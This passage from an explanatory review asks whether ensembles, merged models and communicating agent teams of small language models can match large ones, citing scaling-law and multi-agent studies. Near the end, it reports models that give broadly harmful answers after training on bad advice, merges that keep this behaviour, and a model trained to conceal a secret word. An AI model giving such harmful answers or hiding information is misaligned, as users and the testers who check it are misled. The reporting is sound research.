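Actual constants make this concrete. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote the values for DeepMind's Chinchilla models: L₀ = 1.61, *A* = 406.4, *α* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28. Putting them into the formula, with 20 tokens of text per parameter except where the text is unlimited, gives these losses:

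| Parameters | Training text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion tokens | 2.50 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 1.96 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion tokens | 2.05 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 1.83 |

Under this formula, the 1-billion-parameter model would overtake the 10-billion-parameter one if it had enough text, but neither it nor any other model below about 4 billion parameters would ever match the largest. The 10-billion-parameter model could match the largest, but it would need about 50 trillion tokens.

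Nobody has trained a model on unlimited text, and Huang and colleagues concede that power laws may not hold that far out. They also quote different exponents from Arora and Goyal's, but any positive exponents imply that for every small model there is some larger one it can't match, even with unlimited text. The formula doesn't identify which tasks account for the difference.

### Common tasks take the room

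To find out which tasks a small model misses, Huang and colleagues built a toy problem they could solve exactly. A network learns a mixture of tasks, each of which is to predict some numbers from others. Each task needs several features, quantities the network computes from the input and uses in its prediction. A feature's strength is how much of the task's error it removes. All the tasks share one layer, whose width limits how many features the network can hold.

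Huang and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

To illustrate this rule with invented numbers, suppose that 92% of training examples belong to a common task and 8% to a rare one. Each task has four features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

| Strength of feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
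|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| 1/16 | 0.058 | 0.005 |

The three features with the highest utility all belong to the common task, so a network with room for only three learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. The next highest utility, 0.080, belongs to the main feature of the rare task. A network with room for four features learns that one too, which removes 70% of the rare task's error.

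Going from three features to four gives the network most of a new ability, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.08, less than any of the previous three steps did. Someone who watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

The smaller network could have represented the rare task. If it trained on that task alone, its three features would remove about 96% of the error. Raising the rare task's share of the examples above 10% would also help, because its main feature would then have a higher utility than the common task's third feature and would replace it.

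Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched the theory. When they extended some runs from 100,000 training steps to a million, the tasks that hadn't fitted remained unlearned. When they varied how many features the tasks needed, utility still predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone no longer did, because a network could learn a strong feature of a rare task before a weak feature of a more common one.

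### Rare lessons fade between examples

A network with enough capacity still has to learn the rare task from very few examples. In one of the toy mixtures, the rarest task made up 0.25% of the data. Training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so an update for a common task can undo what the network has just learned about a rare one, an effect called interference.

Width reduces interference between tasks because a task changes the network only through its remaining error. The common tasks soon have little error left in a wide network, so they produce weak updates. They keep changing the parameters of a narrow network because it never fits them completely.

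The simplest case is one neuron and two tasks. Huang and colleagues calculate that, over *G* training steps on the common task, whatever the neuron has learned about the rare task shrinks to roughly

e^(−2*ηG*)

of its original amount, where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% is left after 100 steps and 2% after 200. The next rare example then has almost nothing to build on.

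They tested this in larger toy networks by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next.

### Rare tasks in real language models

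Huang and colleagues then used the open OLMo design to train language models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Natural tasks occur in so many forms that they are hard to count, so the researchers added two artificial tasks whose frequency they could control.

The researchers chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99, which a model could work out only from examples. In the comparison task, each example had two of these tokens followed by a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stood for the sum, which started again at 0 after 99. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so memorising the training half wasn't enough to do well on the test.

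They varied the frequency of task examples from around a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and they did better on both training and unseen examples. On the addition task, only the larger models trained with more frequent examples went from memorising the answers to finding the general rule.

The spacing of the examples also mattered. The models did worse when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in each batch, although the total number was the same.

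The researchers also measured interference directly, in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, they overlapped with that direction at random, often by as much as the signal from the task's own examples.

These experiments qualify Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform equally well. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of every size had roughly the same task loss at a given general loss. When it appeared once per batch, or about once in 4 million tokens, the larger models did better on the task at the same general loss, while the smaller ones levelled off one after another. Du and colleagues used familiar types of exam and maths question, which may be common enough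 in training text for size to matter less.

The toy theory matches the OLMo results, which is good evidence that scarcity in the training data is one reason abilities require larger models. But the added tasks were tiny puzzles, and the largest model was small by current standards. Huang and colleagues present their account as part of the explanation, alongside limits on what a network can represent and differences in how efficiently models use data.

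### Finding the right words to attend to

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears in a model. The study used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed.

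Pythia models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. These amounts make up a head's attention pattern. When a model continues a repeated list, for example, one head might link each token to the one before it, while another finds where the current token appeared earlier and copies what came next.

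Baherwani and colleagues tested four simple abilities:

- repeating a string of text
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people named in a sentence should come next

They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

On the string task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. This variation adds to Zhao and colleagues' finding that the final result depends on luck.

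The gains were sudden even on a smooth metric, the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Scoring can't explain such a jump, but the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been more gradual within that interval.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They ran both on the same prompt and, without changing the earlier checkpoint's parameters, replaced some of its attention patterns with those from the later one. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but could already do most of the remaining computation.

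This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the patterns and the ability appeared. However, they picked the 16 heads that helped most on that prompt. When they repeated the analysis on different strings with the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance but were far from identical.

### Why some patterns are hard to find

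Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that have a single correct attention pattern, which ordinary text does not. In one task, the input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit depends on whether the number of ones in three particular input positions is odd or even. The model has to learn which three positions matter for each output bit.

The model's loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in jumps, as the model learned the correct positions for one output after another. When the researchers pushed its attention towards those positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

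The task became harder as the rows got longer, and it was hardest when about half the positions mattered. This may be because there were more possible sets of positions to choose from. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With rows of 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on just one position or on all of them.

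Adding attention heads helped models learn. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right one. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably.

Changing a model's design can also improve the search. On the same task, a model with 128 very narrow heads succeeded without being any wider overall, while adding layers made performance worse. MLP-Mixer, a design that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned the task about ten times as efficiently, but it did worse than a transformer on a second artificial task.

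If some small models learn a task and others of the same size don't, that size is sufficient for the task, and a developer could train several small models and keep one that happens to learn it. The experiments covered only elementary abilities in models with less than half a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether attention patterns are also what keeps small models from learning something like finding software vulnerabilities.

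### Theories of separate skills

Both studies fit an older idea that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many separate gains. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks, and that they learn the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose the *k*-th most useful quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), and each quantum takes the same number of parameters. A model with *N* parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to *N*, and the loss from those still missing is proportional to *N*^−*α*, a power law like the observed scaling laws. For several Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured *α* to be 0.083. If the theory holds, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta but has only about 17% less loss.

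Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a mixture of 500 small tasks that ranged from common to rare. Networks learned each task suddenly, and different tasks at different network sizes, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens dropped at several. They take this to mean that most predictions depend on several quanta at once.

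The theory also explains little about how skills depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although models learn to predict from short word sequences before longer ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts that skills come in discrete chunks but disputes the theory's account of when and in what order models learn them. It notes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency only under one basic training algorithm.

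*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, a small model trained only on one difficult task may fail because it lacks the simpler skills the task requires, even if it has plenty of capacity.

Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any piece of text takes a few skills, and they test understanding with multiple-choice questions. They show mathematically that, as loss falls, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

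This implies that models can combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training text. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for the training text to include. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be handling some that it was not trained on.

The theory also explains why small changes in loss can matter. In the Chinchilla calculation above, the 100-billion-parameter model's loss is only 11% lower than the 10-billion-parameter model's. But most of that loss is L₀, which no model can remove, and the avoidable part falls by half. Arora and Goyal assume that this avoidable part closely tracks mistakes of understanding.

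Their result depends on that assumption and on the scaling laws, and it doesn't describe how training produces the skills. *Skill-Mix* (2023), a test of whether models can use several skills at once, notes that the theory didn't have to define what combining skills means. The theory also concerns skills within one model, so it makes no prediction about skills spread across several models.

### Small models can often be taught what they miss

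In most of these experiments, small models fail at tasks they could represent. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose toy tasks that every network could learn separately, and they note that developers can often add a missing ability after the main training. The evidence that some capabilities appear only in larger models is therefore much stronger for models trained on the same general mixture of text than for models given special training.

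The simplest remedy is to change the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. Baherwani and colleagues tried a less direct method with 160-million-parameter models, training them briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models learned to complete repeated words earlier, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent gain on numbered lists. The researchers call the results preliminary because the experiments used only four random seeds.

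Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. In one common version, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, instead of only from the token that came next in the text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

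Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training up to an amount of data or compute that grew with the size of the student. Beyond that, it could not achieve a lower loss. It also saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

Once the teacher passed a certain quality, the student could no longer imitate it well, and improving the teacher further made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size. Even so, some students outperformed their teachers.

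This is evidence that distillation does not remove the limits of a small model. But Busbridge and colleagues measured average loss on general web text, and a developer who wants one ability can have the teacher produce examples of just that. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this raises the frequency of the task, so its features no longer compete with everything else on the web. The small Llama that Kim and colleagues studied learned from DeepSeek-R1 in this way.

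A larger model has to be built before a smaller one can be distilled from it. A dangerous ability may therefore appear in large models first, even if small models can eventually acquire it. That would give regulators and safety teams some time to prepare.

### The falling size needed for a given score

Improvements in data, design and training have made small models much more capable. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measure this with "capability density", which is the size of a reference model that performs equally well divided by the model's own size. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 70-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 10. They found that the highest density among open models, measured across five benchmarks, doubled about every 3.3 months.

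The later version of the study, summarised in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025. It estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve every 3.5 months, falling tenfold in about a year.

That rate is probably too fast to apply to abilities in general. Xiao and colleagues say it depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, illustrates the same trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a tenfold reduction in size in about three years.

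The direction of the trend is much clearer than its speed. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the highest score among models that could run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

Li argues that this trend applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions but not to knowledge of obscure facts. A better training method may let a model reason with fewer parameters, but the model can't deduce the year a small museum opened, so it has to store it. Li cites estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so each such fact needs roughly two to five parameters.

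Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained about 91% of the variation in scores. If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, scores for models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, the actual rise was about 0.1 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token.

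Li discarded questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably makes the link with size look neater than it is. Still, the result is what we would expect from Huang and colleagues' account. A way of reasoning is useful in many texts, so training favors retaining it even in a small model, whereas an obscure fact helps with very few predictions and competes with everything else for the model's limited capacity.

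Obscure knowledge is therefore the best-supported example of something that needs a large model, but it is also one of the easiest things to supply from outside. Li cites earlier work in which models were unreliable when recalling less popular facts from memory but succeeded when they could retrieve the information. A small model with a search engine may not need to store such facts, as long as someone has published them and the model can use them.

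## Independent models combined by voting, averaging or selection

A group of small models might have an ability that each of them lacks. In an ensemble, the simplest kind of group, the models answer independently, so any new ability has to come from selecting among their answers, voting on them or averaging them.

### The arithmetic of selecting and voting

Selection by a verifier works even when the members are usually wrong. The formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also applies. If each member succeeds 2% of the time, at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds 87% of the time. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, which is about 150 at a 2% success rate and three million if *p* is one in a million, and it is impossible if *p* is zero.

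Voting on a yes-or-no question needs members that are right more often than not. A majority of three independent voters is right with probability

*p*^3 + 3*p*^2(1 − *p*),

where *p*^3 is the chance that all three are right and the rest is the chance that exactly two are. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8%. Three who are each right 40% of the time fall to 35.2%. Larger votes exaggerate both effects:

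| Chance that each member is right | At least one of 100 is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 87% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 35.2% | About 2% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 64.8% | About 98% |

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others. If each member picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large vote will nearly always pick the right one. But the right answer must already be the most common one, so voting can't make reliable an ability that shows up in only 2% of attempts.

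Averaging probabilities can produce an answer that none of the members would have given. Suppose two models consider three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| The other model | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Average | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |

Alone, one model would answer A and the other C, but together they answer B. If B is correct, the pair has correctly answered a question that both models got wrong, even though they never communicated. This is a small example of system-level emergence. It works only because both models nearly chose B and made different mistakes.

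### Models that fail on the same questions

All these figures assume that the members' errors are independent. With selection, a model that has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt will solve about 87% of problems after a hundred attempts at each. A model that always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest has the same initial success rate, but it will still have solved only 2% after a hundred attempts. Voting also depends on independent errors, since three voters who are each right 60% of the time and always agree will together be right only 60% of the time.

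For averages of numerical predictions, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the models' errors are equally large, average out to zero, and have a correlation of *ρ* between any two models. The squared error of an average of *k* models, as a fraction of one model's squared error, is then

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*.

Adding models shrinks only the part that they don't share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. It averaged 0.77, and stayed about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models removes about 15% of the squared error, and averaging any number of models removes at most 23%. At 0.2, averaging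 three forecasters removes about 53%.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. But models also share errors on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

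At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, which the researchers interpret as collective knowledge. But if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. A perfect selector would therefore score nearly 100% even if the models had no legal knowledge. Comparing the vote with the best model avoids this problem, although a user would have to know in advance which model was best.

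Using better models may not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate. Some of this overlap came from shared origins, as with two versions of Llama. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

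### Which differences between models help

Huang and colleagues' explanation of why small models miss rare tasks also explains when a group of them will. In the earlier example, which had two tasks of four features each, a network that could represent three features used all three for the common task.

Two such networks trained on the same mixture learn the same three features, so averaging them doesn't help on the rare task, and neither would averaging a hundred. But one network with room for six features, the same total as the pair, learns all four features of the common task and the two strongest of the rare task. It removes 88% of the rare task's error. In this case, the premise that combining small models doesn't produce the missing ability is correct.

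Suppose the developer trains one of the two small networks on the rare task alone. That network removes 96% of the rare task's error, more than the six-feature network does. The large network still has the lower average error, because it has learned the common task completely and most examples belong to that task. But the premise no longer holds for the rare ability. The developer only has to know that the rare task matters and send each question to the right network. Averaging the two networks would dilute the specialist's answer with that of a network that has learned nothing about the task.

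Random differences between training runs can also help when success depends on chance rather than model capacity, as with the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied. If a fifth of training runs succeed, there is an 89% chance that at least one run in ten will succeed.

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), researchers trained GPT-style language models on general text, then split each model into copies and trained the copies separately on different domains. At several sizes, including 125 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the split models could outperform the next larger ordinary model at the same compute. The one exception was between 350 and 760 million parameters, where moving to a single larger model was the better choice.

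Using different models also protects against choosing a weak one. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters wrote programs for 21 competitions, and competition scores determined which programs were kept. The group's final program was typically 25.4% better than the average member's. Its 5.8% lead over the best member's could easily have been chance. The group therefore did about as well as its best member without anyone having to know which one that was. The members weren't fully independent, since later rounds built on earlier programs.

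### One large model or several small ones

These examples don't show whether a developer should spend a fixed budget on one large model or several smaller ones. If every model trains on the same amount of text, ten models with 1 billion parameters each together take about as much compute to train and run as one model with 10 billion.

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, answered this question exactly for a very simple kind of model. Each model computes a number of fixed, random functions of its input, called random features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. If *K* such models train on the same data, the error of their average is

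bias² + variance/*K*.

Averaging reduces the variance, which is the part of the error that comes from each model's particular random features. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many models of the same size. Splitting a fixed number of features among more models therefore lowers the variance through averaging but leaves each model with fewer features.

Ruben and colleagues proved that one large model has the lowest error, and that the error rises with every further split. This holds if the developer tunes a setting called the ridge, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). Splitting barely raises the error when each small model still has many more features than there are training examples. Their tests on image classification matched the theory.

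The theorem doesn't cover specialists, because it assumes every member has the same data and task. Unlike real neural networks, random-feature models also can't learn new features. Ruben and colleagues suggest that these differences, or poorly controlled overfitting, explain why ensembles sometimes win in practice.

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared one wide image classifier with an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones with the same total number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the single network scored 80.6% and the ensemble 82.52%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues, 2020) found a similar advantage for several medium-sized networks after tuning the settings that control overfitting separately for each network size. But *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the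 Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that ensembles and single networks of the same total size perform about equally.

Lobacheva and colleagues' networks made 200 passes over the same images during training. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, but that may change. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while training compute grows fourfold. They asked what a developer with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text should do.

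Repeating the text too often or making the model too large led to overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The loss then fell steadily as the model grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models was lower, at 3.34, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. The researchers conclude that two models of this size are better than one with 600 million parameters.

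They suggest that this happens because text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to rely on one clue, while separately trained models may learn different ones. The gains also appeared on tests of ability. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text, one copy averaged 35.8% on three maths tests and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. They didn't compare this ensemble with a single model of the same total size.

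The members couldn't be too small. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than the single large model, so adding more members would never close the gap. Kim, Kotha and colleagues also used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate training text for one new model of the same size as each member. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. One small model could evidently hold most of what the ensemble had learned, and the ensemble mainly helped by getting more out of scarce data.

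Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a larger advantage in similar conditions. They trained models for up to 40 passes over 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four models with 85 million parameters each had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model with 340 million. Across six model designs, the advantage of four-member ensembles ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Like the formulas above, their theory divides the error into a part that all members share and a part that is inversely proportional to the number of members. Overfitting increases the second part, so averaging helps most late in training.

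However, Yang and colleagues used no weight decay in these comparisons. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that large models need a lot of weight decay when data is scarce, so part of the gap may come from poor tuning of the large model. The tuned comparison is therefore better evidence that ensembles perform better when data is scarce.

When data is more plentiful, a single large model still usually does better than an ensemble of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared single models with pairs and triples of smaller models, matching either total parameters or training compute. The models came mostly from existing families such as Pythia and Qwen. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model.

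The gap shrank as the models grew, and a simple calculation suggests why. Compare *S* models of *N* parameters each with one model of *SN* parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. Under the usual scaling law, the larger model improves on each small one by

*a*(1 − *S*^−*α*)*N*^−*α*.

Averaging improves on the small models by the amount of useful disagreement between them, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found to be roughly

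*c*(1 − 1/*S*)*N*^−*γ*.

Here *a*, *c*, *α* and *γ* are positive constants. Both gains shrink as *N* grows, but the gain from averaging shrinks more slowly because *γ* was smaller than *α*. If both laws continue to hold, the ensemble eventually performs better, though this is a long extrapolation. Most of the ensembles tested on ordinary text had not reached the crossover, but some had on specialised material such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where the models disagreed more.

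This is weak support for replacing a large model with many small ones, because the predicted advantage begins only above a certain member size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues likewise found that 300-million-parameter members worked and 150-million-parameter members didn't. Plain averaging may therefore be more useful for combining large models, a case the argument about danger doesn't cover.

A developer can save compute by training one model part of the way and then continuing with several copies that see the remaining text in different orders, but this also reduces the benefit of combining them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that copies made halfway through training lose about 63% of the useful disagreement that fully separate models would have, and that copies made with 10% of training left lose about 82%. They also tried rewarding models for disagreeing, but this made each model worse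 and largely cancelled out the gain.

### Choosing the best model with hindsight

One much more dramatic result concerns selection instead of averaging. In December 2025, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, tested 71 open language models from several families and measured each one's loss on every text in a collection. They then assumed an oracle, an ideal selector that always picks the model with the lowest loss on each text. With *P* as the total number of parameters in billions, they fitted these scaling laws:

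- best single models: loss = 1.11/*P*^0.358 + 2.21
- groups with an oracle: loss = 2.02/*P*^0.350 + 1.25

The estimated limit is 43% lower for groups than for single models. According to these formulas, a group with about 8.5 billion parameters in total would beat a single model of any size. A real system that did this would be strong evidence that combinations of small models can replace large ones.

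But the oracle chooses after seeing how well each model predicted the text, which can greatly distort the result. For example, suppose one model always gives heads a probability of 90% and another always gives tails 90%. Neither prediction contains any information about how the coin will land, and on a fair coin each model has an average loss of 1.20. The lowest average loss that any real predictor can achieve is 0.69, by giving both sides 50%. The oracle scores 0.11 because it always picks the model that favored the side that came up.

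The distortion in the study is probably smaller, because the oracle chose one model for each whole text and luck tends to even out over a long text. Still, Lu and colleagues say explicitly that their law describes an upper limit and that no working system could make these choices. They also don't count the computation needed to run every model to find the best one, and they didn't restrict the groups to small models. On the Colombian law questions, a similar ideal selector would have scored 98.4%, while the vote scored 84.3%.

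Lu and colleagues' comparison of pairs is more informative, since every pair had the same benefit of hindsight. Pairs from the same family had an estimated limit of 2.23, no better than single models, while pairs from different families had an estimated limit of 2.04. This supports the view that a second model helps mainly when its training or design differs from the first model's.

### Averaging parameters instead of answers

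A developer can also merge models by averaging their parameters. Unlike an ensemble, the result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than either parent. Merging usually requires parents with the same design and the same starting model, because otherwise a given parameter can have a different function in each.

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged adapters, which are small sets of parameter changes added to a finished model to teach it something new. They studied how merging affects abilities that models gained in training without being trained for them. They call these abilities emergent, but they didn't compare models of different sizes, so their results don't concern emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense.

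Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging two adapters can create an ability that both parents largely lack. The adapters taught a model to answer questions about a second model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify that activity, the other had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third adapter had trained on both tasks together. Each adapter had to identify a secret word that the second model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised.

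The jointly trained adapter found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent found it more than 9.5% of the time. Various ways of merging the parents gave between 6.2% and 12.6%. Zhou and Rodolà found that no weighted sum of the parents could produce 63% to 70% of the joint adapter's parameter changes, measured by squared size. Even choosing different weights for different parts of the network barely helped.

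Merging preserved a behaviour that both original models had. Zhou and Rodolà used models that began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after other researchers trained them on bad medical or financial advice. Merging the medical and financial models preserved 83% to 96% of this wider misbehaviour. When they merged a harmful adapter with a harmless one in equal parts, almost none of it remained.

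Smaller shares of the harmless adapter reduced the wider misbehaviour more than the bad advice that the model had learned directly. In one medical model, a 40% share left 10% of the wider misbehaviour but 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions could therefore conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical answers.

These experiments used adapters for models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and merging whole models might give different results. But the merged network would still have the same number of parameters as each parent, so merging can't produce an ability that needs more capacity than the parents have.

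## Teams of agents that communicate

Agents that exchange messages while they work can continue from one another's partial results. An ensemble combines only finished answers, so it can't help with a task that no member finishes. If any arrangement produces system-level emergence, it is probably a team of communicating agents. Fair tests compare the team both with the same number of agents working separately and with a single agent that has the whole team's budget.

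*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons. In one game, teams of five usually succeeded where single agents never had. Other 2026 studies found that teams had no advantage, or mainly finished sooner. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement.

### Copies of one model with a shared log

Park and colleagues built their game-playing teams from copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their results are about combining copies of a large model. The agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles on a grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, controls and goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and later levels build on lessons from earlier ones. On each level, an agent can take at most five times as many actions as a typical human player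 needed. Reasoning and note-taking don't count as actions.

All members of a team received the same instructions, and none had a special role. Each agent began by declaring an approach different from its teammates'. It then posted its findings, failures and scores to shared files. Under the instructions, agents could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and had to keep at least one difference even then. Every agent played its own copy of the game, so one agent's success on a level didn't advance the others, but they could follow its notes. Agents that got ahead had to stop playing until their teammates caught up.

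A team solved a game if any member finished every level. Park and colleagues ran 20 trials of each team size on each game. They also ran 64 solo trials per game and used these to calculate how often at least one of *k* independent agents would succeed. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, compared with 1.4% for three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for five independent agents. By this average, it took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five.

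All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four games. The solo counts and the last column in this table follow from the published rates:

| Game | Solo successes in 64 trials | Five independent agents | Team of five | 33 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 20% | 52% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% | 52% |
| Other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
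| Average | | 2.2% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

LP85 and FT09 account for almost 90% of the team's advantage over five independent agents. In 20 trials, the teams succeeded only four times on AR25 and three times on SB26, which could easily be luck. In the table, 33 independent agents match a team of five only on average. They do better than the team on AR25 and SB26 but never solve LP85.

Park and colleagues suggest that the benefit of communication grows with team size. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Teams of three succeeded in about 23 of 500 trials, and 18 of those successes were on FT09, so the comparison between teams of three and teams of five depends on a handful of games.

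The unsolved games give slightly broader support. Teams of five reached a further level than five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games and fell short on the other seven, by at most 0.85 levels.

### A game that no single agent finished

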